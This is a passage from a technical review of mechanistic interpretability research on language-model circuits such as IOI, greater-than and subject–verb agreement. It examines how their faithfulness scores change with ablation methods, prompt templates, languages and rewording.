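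They combined circuits by applying set operations to the masks. The union of two circuits, for example, keeps every number that belongs to at least one of them. They report that combined circuits account for the model's behaviour on operations that the original circuits did not cover. This supports the idea that circuits can be combined, at least in a model trained only on operations designed to fit together. A union leaves both sets of components switched on, which is different from running one operation on the output of another. It also contains more of the model than either circuit alone, so the natural control is an equally large union of unrelated circuits.

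### Training time and model size

Tigges and colleagues made the most direct comparison of heads with algorithms. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and making a verb agree with its subject. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

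Individual heads changed roles while performance held steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on. Circuits in larger models kept more of their nodes from one checkpoint to the next, but the pronoun circuit could still change substantially late in training.

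To test whether the algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads afresh at each IOI checkpoint and measured how much each step depended on them:

share explained = effect of ablating the named heads ÷ effect of ablating every component that could act on the same target

For instance, the inhibition heads' share is their effect on the movers divided by the effect of ablating all earlier heads that could influence the movers. The shares were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the movers and copy-suppression heads together. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

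This is good evidence that the broad IOI algorithm persists even when different heads carry it out. However, a share of 50% still leaves half the effect to other components, and the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the larger ones, has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on IOI, in one family of models with the same training data, and caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads mattered more in larger models, which suggests that the balance between mechanisms can change with size.

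### English and Spanish

There is less evidence on reuse across languages. In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish in Google's Gemma 2B, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agreement circuits can be consistent across languages. Lan and colleagues found that ablating the components Llama-2 7B uses to continue series in English also affects its continuation of Spanish number words and months. Such an ablation can show that both languages depend on the same components, but not that those components carry the same information in each, because a shared head can also carry signals specific to one language.

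## Published circuits run on inputs they were not fitted to

A circuit's published score applies to the prompts and the ablation its discoverers chose. The IOI circuit's 87%, for example, is an average over 15 templates in two name orders, with mean ablation of whole heads. One way to test how much further a circuit applies is to keep it as published and change the scoring, the prompts or both. A poor result then can't come from a new search picking different edges, though it can still come from the scoring method rather than the circuit.

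### The IOI circuit under other scoring methods

Scoring a circuit requires six choices, according to Miller and colleagues: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which values to substitute; whether to treat token positions separately; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

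They then rescored the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
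| Compute the averages from more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use the BABA name order instead of ABBA | Higher |
| Take the ratio for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

The first row is the most troubling. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating all other edges at those positions is the test that best fits their claim. Under that test, the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues would have had less confidence in the circuit if they had seen such a score, and might have included different edges.

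The circuit matches the model better on "John and Mary ... John" than on "Mary and John ... John", even though the three-step algorithm (find the names, remove any that repeats, output the one that remains) doesn't depend on which name comes first.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes a docstring, the documentation inside a Python function, by supplying the name of the next parameter. Heimersheim and Janiak found it in 2023 in a four-layer attention-only model and tested it with resample ablation of nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit performed significantly better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. It also performed much worse when they restricted it to the token positions in its original description, which suggests that its heads are also important at other positions in the prompt.

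The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy under resample ablation was 0%. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the activations substituted from it favour a wrong answer. Mean ablation doesn't favour a wrong answer in this way, and applying it to the entire model leaves accuracy at about 33%, the level of guessing. The 0% therefore reflects the substituted activations as well as the circuit. It also doesn't refute the published claim, because the researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found everything it needs.

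### Extreme scores on single prompts

Even with one scoring method, the IOI circuit's score varied widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. They argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average.

Frank Zhengqing Wu, Francesco Tonin and Volkan Cevher replied in June 2026, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, that the extreme scores mostly come from the fraction used to compute them. For each prompt they define the effect Q as the change in the model's preference for the right answer between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. They then compute

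unfaithfulness = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)| = |Q(model) − Q(circuit)| / |Q(model)|

The numerator on the right is the gap between the circuit and the model. In an invented example, a gap of 0.100 gives an unfaithfulness of 0.17 when the model's effect is 0.600. On a second prompt, the circuit is closer to the model, with a gap of 0.040, but its unfaithfulness is 20 because the model's effect is only 0.002.

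To test this, Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, so poor scores cannot result from fitting one circuit to the average prompt. At a target size of 826 edges, the circuits for most prompts from one template had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of only 31 edges had scored 0.267, and some larger circuits reached about 80. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports milder unevenness, with faithfulness approaching 1 slowly and unsteadily as the researchers added features to a circuit.

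Because single scores vary so much, Wu, Tonin and Cevher assigned each circuit size the worst score found at that size or any larger one. By this measure, prompts with a weak effect had the highest unfaithfulness, while the gap tended to grow with the strength of the effect. They found the same pattern for agreement, IOI and greater-than prompts, in GPT-2 small and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

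Wu, Tonin and Cevher also explain why a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of a weak effect. The most important edges contribute much more to a strong effect than to a weak one, while the minor edges contribute only slightly more. Suppose the important edges contribute 0.90 and the minor ones 0.10 on one prompt, and 0.06 and 0.04 on another. A circuit of just the important edges captures 90% of the first effect and 60% of the second. They call this selective contribution scaling, and they recommend more leniency in overall scores for prompts where the model's effect is small.

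This is a convincing explanation for scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, but a less convincing one for the wide spread among ordinary IOI prompts. GPT-2 small usually scores the right name clearly higher than the wrong one, so few of the denominators should be near zero. The growing gap also means that the largest absolute errors tend to occur where the model's behaviour is strongest, which is where an explanation ought to work.

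### The worst cases among a million pairs

KL divergence doesn't divide by the size of an effect, so it avoids the problem of small denominators. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used it to look for the prompts on which the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits fail most badly. The search was adversarial only in that it focused on the worst results, since all the prompts were ordinary examples of the original tasks.

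The test used resample ablation, so each clean prompt needed a corrupted partner. In the main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. A sentence about a basketball in a house could therefore receive activations from one about a drink in a garden. In a second experiment, they used a million matched pairs, in which the two prompts differed only in the details that the original studies had changed, such as the names. Lower numbers are better.

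| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Mixed: mean | Mixed: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a divergence of 0.59 means that the model gives its likely tokens about 1.8 times the probability that the circuit does, on a geometric average. At a divergence of 8.83, the ratio is nearly 7,000.

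The two researchers defend the mixed pairs by arguing that nothing in the three-step algorithm depends on the object or the place. But those details affect how likely the model is to continue with "the" or "her" instead of a name, and KL divergence includes that difference. So the matched pairs are the fairer test of whether the circuit selects the right name.

The circuit sometimes fails that test outright. One matched prompt begins "Then, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house" and ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top prediction is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", more than six logits ahead of its next choice. In all ten of the worst matched cases listed, the circuit's top prediction is the repeated name, which it is supposed to avoid. In three of them, including this one, the corrupted prompt also contains that name, so the substituted activations may partly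 explain the error. That explanation does not apply to the other seven, whose corrupted prompts do not contain the name.

Kisses and necklaces appear in six of the ten worst mixed cases and seven of the ten worst matched ones, and divergences for these objects are also high in the full set of mixed pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, but they haven't identified any. The data contain just eight objects, and the basketball also appears in several of the worst cases. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the object matters than that romance does.

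For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst mixed cases share one corrupted prompt, whose function has a parameter called "file". In most of them the circuit predicts "file", which isn't in the clean prompt. The greater-than circuit does much better, with the same top prediction as the model in each of its ten worst mixed cases. Those cases are its worst because only five two-digit endings are valid after "1694", while the corrupted prompt, ending in "01", permits almost any, so the substituted activations favour a very different set of years.

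To say how bad a circuit can be on nearly all prompts, a researcher needs to know how many to test. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a formula for this. The researcher sorts *n* independent divergences from lowest to highest and, to be safe, picks one slightly above the percentile *p* of interest, at rank *k* = (p + ε)n, rounded up. The chance that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is

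F(k − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. The bound fails only if *k* or more of the *n* draws fall below the true percentile, and each draw does so with probability *p*. For the 99th percentile with ε = 0.005, 1,049 prompts give 95% confidence. That is a modest number, but the guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way. It does not extend to a new template or an object outside the original list.

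### How circuits compare with random subgraphs

A score such as 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary subgraph of the model would score. Claudia Shi and colleagues addressed this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by running statistical tests on six published circuits. Two are from compiled transformers, whose correct circuits are known. The others are the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and an induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model.

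Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence. The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed the share to lie between 40% and 60%.
- Independence. Once a researcher ablates the circuit, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task, so its scores should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
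- Minimality. Every edge should matter. To decide how much is enough, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in the score. They repeat this thousands of times, then check whether removing each real edge has a larger effect than removing most of the random ones.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
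|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | same output | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The paper contradicts itself on the last entry, the docstring circuit. The main text describes the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges have a significant effect.

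Equivalence is a strict test, because a circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails it despite being an excellent approximation. The independence test can be too lenient. A circuit can pass if the test isn't sensitive enough to detect an existing relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, faithfulness both rose and fell, which they link to components such as the negative movers.

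Two less strict tests compare the circuits with random ones, built from random paths between the model's input and its output. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. A random circuit of that size can easily lack one of the few edges the task needs, so this result is less surprising than it sounds, but it does show that the published edges are far from arbitrary.

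In the other test, Shi and colleagues ablated each circuit and compared the damage with that from ablating random edges outside it. For all four circuits discovered in trained models, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges. But for IOI and greater-than, it also did more damage than ablating the whole model. When the ablation uses activations from a corrupted prompt, ablating the whole model is the same as running it on that prompt, which may leave it fairly neutral between the answers. Ablating only part of the model can push it towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

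### Sentences in which both names repeat

All these tests use only the sentence types on which researchers found the circuits. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) instead wrote new IOI sentences on which the three-step algorithm should fail.

In the usual sentence, only "John" repeats. The DoubleIO version inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice. (IO stands for the indirect object, the right answer.) The algorithm removes every repeated name, so it has nothing left to output. The TripleIO version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. Even an algorithm modified to remove only the most frequent name would then wrongly output "John".

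Wang and colleagues had already tested the full model with an inserted sentence of this kind. The model made more errors but still usually chose correctly. Nainani and colleagues also ran the unchanged circuit on 200 sentences of each type and scored it by the plain ratio of logit differences.

| | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
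| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Faithfulness (circuit divided by model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model does worse on the new sentences. At these average differences, its probability for "Mary" against "John" falls from about 97% to 89% and then to 77%. The circuit's performance hardly drops, and on TripleIO it is slightly better than on the original sentences. A circuit that does a task better than the model can't be showing how the model does it, and the faithfulness of 2.586 reflects this. The circuit's accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that it generalises almost perfectly.

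Most heads in the circuit attended to much the same places as before, and their attention typically changed by less than 0.05. Inhibition head 8.6 changed markedly on both new sentence types, and induction heads 5.5 and 5.8 changed on DoubleIO. Several heads, including the movers that copy the answer, changed more in the full model than in the circuit.

### How the ablation gives the answer away

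Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's unexpected success to the ablation used to test it. They call the effect "S2 hacking", after Wang and colleagues' label for the second mention of the subject, which is the second "John" in the example. It works as follows on a DoubleIO sentence:

1. The original sentences repeat only "John". When Wang and colleagues searched for important paths, they therefore found that the duplicate-token heads matter at the second "John". These heads had no second "Mary" to process.
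2. The circuit keeps the paths from the second "John" and omits the corresponding paths from every other token.
3. To test the circuit, a researcher replaces everything outside it with average activations. On DoubleIO, this erases the signal that "Mary" has also occurred before.
4. The duplicate-token and induction heads can now report only one repeat, that of "John".
5. The inhibition heads receive this one-sided report and turn the movers away from "John".
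6. The movers copy "Mary".

The full model has to choose between two repeated names, but the only candidate for removal that the circuit receives is the wrong answer. The circuit needs no new ability to succeed, because the ablation makes the harder sentence similar to the original. This can't happen on the original sentences, which have only one repeated name.

To find where the circuit departs from the model, Nainani and colleagues compared two ratios on 50 sentences:

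confidence ratio = attention that helps the right answer / attention that helps the wrong answer

functional faithfulness = attention to a token in the circuit / attention to the same token in the full model

An inhibition head helps when it attends to the second "John" and hurts when it attends to the second "Mary", because the movers avoid whichever name it attends to. The two ratios show that a chain of heads treats the names about equally in the full model but favours the helpful one in the circuit.

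| Head | In the full model | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | Confidence ratio near 1 | Well above 1 |
| Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 | Near 1 | Well above 1 |
| Inhibition head 8.6 | Near 1 | Above 2 |

In the circuit, head 8.6 also attends about twice as much to the second "John" as it does in the model. The movers' output then favours "Mary" more strongly.

Other heads behave much the same with or without the ablation. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend equally to both names in the model and in the circuit. Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 and induction head 6.9 already prefer the second "John" in the full model. Nainani and colleagues suggest that heads like these help the model get DoubleIO right most of the time. They don't explain why the inhibition and induction heads prefer "John" when "Mary" is repeated too.

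Position-specific ablation can thus give the circuit information about the answer, because the researcher uses knowledge of which mention of which name is the subject to decide what to leave intact. Any circuit that restricts its heads to labelled positions carries the same risk when run on a sentence with a different structure. The sign of this problem is a circuit that outperforms the model.

### Restoring the missing paths

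If the lost signal about "Mary" explains the overshoot, restoring it should bring the circuit closer to the model. Nainani and colleagues added the paths from each token in turn. On DoubleIO, adding the paths from the second "Mary" gave the best match. Paths from the first "Mary" had little effect, and paths from other tokens made the match worse. On TripleIO, the circuit needed the paths from both the second and the third "Mary".

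Each extra mention of "Mary" adds two edges for each of the three duplicate-token heads and each of the two previous-token heads, ten in total. The resulting circuits compare as follows.

| | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Jaccard index with the original, edges | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |
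| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 0.765 | 0.79 |

The last figure is 0.778 in the paper's table but 0.79 in its text, and 0.974 divided by 1.227 is 0.79.

The new circuits no longer outperform the model, but the error shrank much more on TripleIO than on DoubleIO. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference went from 1.95 above the model's to 0.25 below it. On DoubleIO, it went from 0.60 above to 0.50 below. The added paths are clearly relevant, but the circuits still lack something that helps the model choose "Mary".

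The complete overlap in heads also needs careful interpretation, because Nainani and colleagues began with the old circuit and restored paths to it, a procedure that can add edges but has no step for discarding heads. They found better evidence in a separate analysis by repeating Wang and colleagues' path patching on the new sentences. The same movers had the largest direct effects on the answer, and no other head had a large enough effect to be included with them. The same inhibition heads had the largest effects on the movers' queries, and the same earlier heads affected the inhibition heads. The earlier heads' output helped the model at the second "John" but hurt it at the second "Mary", where it led the inhibition heads to suppress the right answer.

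### Name order and the missing rule

Both names are marked as repeats, so something else must make the model favour one of them. Nainani and colleagues looked for a head that treats the names differently and noticed that both the model and the DoubleIO circuit perform better when the right answer is the first name in the sentence.

They trace this to previous-token head 2.2, which seems to attend more to whichever name comes first, "Mary" or "John". The other previous-token head in the circuit, 4.11, attends to both names about equally in either order.

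That makes head 2.2 a plausible place for the choice to begin, but the direction of the effect is puzzling. In the original circuit, previous-token heads help induction heads detect a repeat, and the inhibition heads then suppress the repeated name. More attention to "Mary" should therefore increase the suppression of "Mary" and make the model worse when that name comes first, but the model does better. The evidence that head 2.2 responds to name order is good, but Nainani and colleagues leave the details of how the model chooses between the names to future work.

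In every DoubleIO and TripleIO template, the wrong name is still the subject of the last clause, so a model could get them all right by a simpler rule than counting repeats, which is to avoid the person who gives or speaks. This rule can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because repeating "Mary" lowers its performance. A set of sentences that varied who acts last would help to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of being the last subject.

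The heads in the IOI circuit kept their roles on the new sentences, but the algorithm meant to describe them failed. Duplicate-token heads still mark repeated names, inhibition heads still steer the mover heads, and the mover heads still copy a name. The algorithm removes every repeated name, which would leave no name to copy, yet GPT-2 small still prefers the correct one.

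## Circuits found for reworded prompts and different templates

Running a published circuit on new sentences shows how well it works on them, but not which circuit a new search would have found. Other studies therefore repeat the search after each change to the prompt and compare the edges or heads found. Their findings seem to conflict. In one study, circuits for two groups of sentences share almost no edges. In another, rewording the instructions changes the circuit about as much as using different examples does.

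### Subject–verb agreement in different sentence frames

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard reported in 2025 that rewording the prompts could dramatically change an automatically discovered circuit, even when people would consider the task the same. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute this to templates. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts from several templates and searched for a separate circuit for each prompt.

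To score an edge, they moved the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in 200 small steps and added up

score = sum over steps *k* of g(k) · (a(k+1) − a(k))

Here a(k) is the edge's activation at step *k*, and g(k) is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that activation. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative. The Jaccard index was then computed for each of the 499,500 pairs of circuits.

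The agreement task asks for a singular or plural verb. The examples below fill some of the published templates with sample words.

| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Noun that decides the verb |
|---|---|---|
| The author from the towns | The authors from the towns | first |
| The author next to the guards | The authors next to the guards | first |
| The author that the guards like | The authors that the guards like | first |
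| The guards said the author | The guards said the authors | last |
| The guards that the author | The guards that the authors | last |

In GPT-2 small, the agreement circuits fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the search can't explain this pattern, because it would lower the overlap within the groups too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits also depended on the template in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and for IOI and greater-than prompts in both models. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is less certain, because even with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's edges, the circuits' average unfaithfulness stayed above the limit of 0.2 that the researchers set for the other cases.

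One possible but untested reason for the split is that the templates put the deciding noun in different places. In "The guards said the author", it is the last word, so its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The author next to the guards", an attention head has to bring that information from an earlier position, past a plural noun that would take the wrong verb form. Both sentences follow the same grammatical rule, but the model needs this extra step for the second. The sentences are also not paraphrases, since they differ in meaning as well as structure.

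Circuits for different prompts can share few edges. In the study, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent", which might continue "likes", has 754. They share 164 edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.126. This is still about ten times the overlap between two random sets of these sizes, which would share about 17 edges. The difference between the circuits may matter in practice, because the first circuit pushed the prediction the wrong way when the researchers ran it on the second prompt.

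Overlap between templates was higher on two programming tasks in an ordinary transformer trained on code. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other was to distinguish what should follow "else" from what should follow "elif". With circuits of about 5.2% of the model's edges, the average index between templates was 0.37 for quotation marks and 0.39 for "else". Two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03.

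Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because an unlimited number of templates can express the task. For the same reason, they warn that editing a circuit found on known templates may have unexpected effects on new ones. The warning is reasonable, but their own results weaken the argument for impossibility. Their 15 agreement templates, each with a singular and a plural version, produced two main groups, so a few circuits could still be enough for an unlimited number of templates.

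They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, instead of relying on people to judge which prompts belong together. Researchers could apply this definition directly to a model, but they would first have to decide how much two circuits must overlap to count as the same.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

A list of edges doesn't show what information passes along them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a method called ACC++ that traces which earlier outputs made a head attend to a particular token. (ACC stands for attention-causal communication.)

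The method starts from a head's attention score, which depends on the residual stream vectors x(i) and x(j) at the attending and attended positions. Franco and colleagues combine the head's query and key matrices and split the result into pairs of directions, u(k) and v(k):

score(i, j) = sum over k of σ(k) · (u(k) · x(i)) · (v(k) · x(j))

Each pair acts as a channel, and σ(k) is its strength. The score rises when x(i) has a large component along u(k) and x(j) has a large one along v(k). Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers can calculate how much each earlier component contributed to each channel. They trace a circuit as follows:

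1. Choose a head that directly affects the answer, and a pair of positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the vector at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Treat each combination of a component and a direction as a candidate signal. For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, this gives about 7,500 candidates.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, then remove the candidates in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.
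5. Do the same for the attended side, then move back to the heads that wrote these signals and repeat.

This takes one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so the choice of corrupted prompt can't affect the circuit. However, the method explains attention but doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, and its threshold comes from a rule of thumb.

### Name order in GPT-2 and wording in Pythia

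Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to IOI prompts with 15 wordings, each in the ABBA and BABA name orders. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. The circuits averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 small and 147 in Pythia-160M. They then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. An edge counted as shared only if its signal had the same direction in both circuits, which is stricter than comparing edges alone.

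The GPT-2 circuits split cleanly into one group for each name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. The Pythia circuits formed a larger number of small groups based on wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". The models differed in this way despite being similar in size and doing the same task, so a test of one model's sensitivity to wording is weak evidence about another's.

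The split by name order may help explain why the published IOI circuit matched GPT-2 small better on BABA sentences than on ABBA ones. Wang and colleagues fitted a single circuit to both orders, and a compromise between two sets of signals could easily suit one order better than the other.

Franco and colleagues chose the most typical circuit from each GPT-2 group and compared the signals that reached each head, many of which were similar. The clearest exception was mover head 9.9, which copies the answer in both name orders but receives very different signals at the final "to".

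In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In an ABBA prompt such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so the same signal would pick out "Daniel" instead of "Justin". The signals that identify "Justin" have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

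Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head relies on different mechanisms in the two orders. However, part of the difference could arise because the model sends opposite values through the same channel. The combined signals at "to" point in roughly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative), and Merullo and colleagues had already switched which name head 9.9 avoids by reversing a single vector. Opposite values would not account for all the differences in edges and directions between the two groups.

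The descriptions of the signals are also tentative, since language models both proposed them from examples and judged how well they fitted. In a statistical test comparing strongly activating examples with random ones, the descriptions fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### The same sentences in four languages

Ablation studies had not shown whether heads shared between languages carry the same information in each. Franco and colleagues tested this in mGPT, a multilingual model, using IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and repeated the analysis in Gemma-2 2B.

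The components were largely the same across languages, but the signals often differed. In mGPT, the circuits split first by name order and then by language. By this measure, translating a sentence changes its circuit less than swapping the two names does. Spanish and Portuguese circuits were mixed together more than those of the other languages.

The more two languages differed, the more their circuits also tended to differ. Across the six language pairs, the distance between circuits in mGPT had a correlation of 0.83 with a measure of difference in syntax and 0.88 with a measure based on common ancestry. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, and six pairs from four languages are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since each language appears in three of the pairs and three of the four languages are Romance.

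### Rewording the instructions for a rating

The studies so far change the sentence the model has to complete. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) also changes the instructions around a text the model has to assess. Developers often use language models as judges in this way, for example to grade other models' answers.

The study covers five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 small, and five kinds of judgement: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how good an answer is, and how positive a review is. The researchers measured the model's rating as an average weighted by probability:

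expected rating = sum over *r* from 1 to 5 of r · P(r)

They compared prompts that deserved a high rating with similar prompts that deserved a low one, and averaged each edge's score over many such pairs. Each circuit therefore describes a judgement task rather than a single prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

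Feldhus and colleagues also measured how much the circuits vary when the wording stays the same. They randomly split the pairs for each task into two halves, found a circuit from each half and compared the top 100 edges, repeating this ten times. The average overlaps for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, were as follows.

| Judgement | Jaccard index between halves |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.756 |
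| Similarity of two sentences | 0.752 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.617 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.592 |
| Quality of an answer | 0.435 |

Chance would give an index below 0.07. If both circuits have exactly 100 edges, they share about 86 at an index of 0.756 and about 61 at 0.435. Two searches with identical instructions can thus find circuits that differ in more than a third of their edges.

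When the researchers paraphrased the instructions and traced the circuits again, the new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as the two halves overlapped each other. Only renaming the field labels (the words that mark the parts of the prompt) noticeably reduced the overlap.

This is good evidence that paraphrasing has no large effect on these circuits, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. Circuits found on two halves of the data overlap less because the halves contain different examples. If the original and paraphrased prompts contained the same examples, their circuits wouldn't differ for that reason, so an equal overlap would mean that paraphrasing changes the circuit about as much as drawing new examples does.

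Analysis of individual heads suggests why labels might matter more than the rest of the instructions. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, several heads carry information to the token "Rating", near the point where the model gives its score. Renaming such a label changes a token that the circuit uses to produce the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the paraphrase test doesn't establish it.

Asking for a different kind of answer had a much clearer effect. For judgements of grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, Feldhus and colleagues examined 17 heads in the circuits for a 1–5 rating and a yes-or-no answer. Three heads belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes-or-no circuit, so the Jaccard index for these heads was 0.18. For sentence similarity, the circuits shared 10 of 25 heads. The model's answers could also disagree: it rated the similarity of one pair of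 sentences as 3 out of 5, but said "No" when asked whether they were similar.

### Several circuits for one question

Searches on different prompts can also find different circuits because the search itself is imprecise. In *Query Circuits*, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez tried to explain a model's response to a single question and found that searching on that question alone often produced a poor circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits for single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A circuit of the same size based on scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance.

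They give two reasons: the scores from one prompt are noisy, and scoring edges separately ignores how they work together. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, because an edge that scores highly on just one prompt by chance is no longer selected.

Their solution, best-of-N sampling, uses variations of the question to generate more candidates:

1. Write nine variations of the question.
2. Score the model's edges separately on the original and on each variation, and build a circuit from each set of scores.
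3. Run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one that matches the model best.

To measure the match, they use a score that penalises a circuit equally for falling short of the model and for overshooting it:

match = 1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted baseline|, 1)

For MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and the researchers looked for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The best circuit with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model's edges, had an average score of 0.6. A circuit found from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to match that score. Averaging edge scores across the question and its paraphrases was no better than using the question alone, perhaps because averaging gives less weight to edges that matter only for the original wording.

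Searching with a paraphrase can find a better circuit for the original question than searching with the question itself. Every candidate has to explain the same response, so some of the differences between circuits for paraphrases must come from errors in the search. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the best of ten circuits using the same question and score that they then reported, which favours circuits that match the answer by luck.

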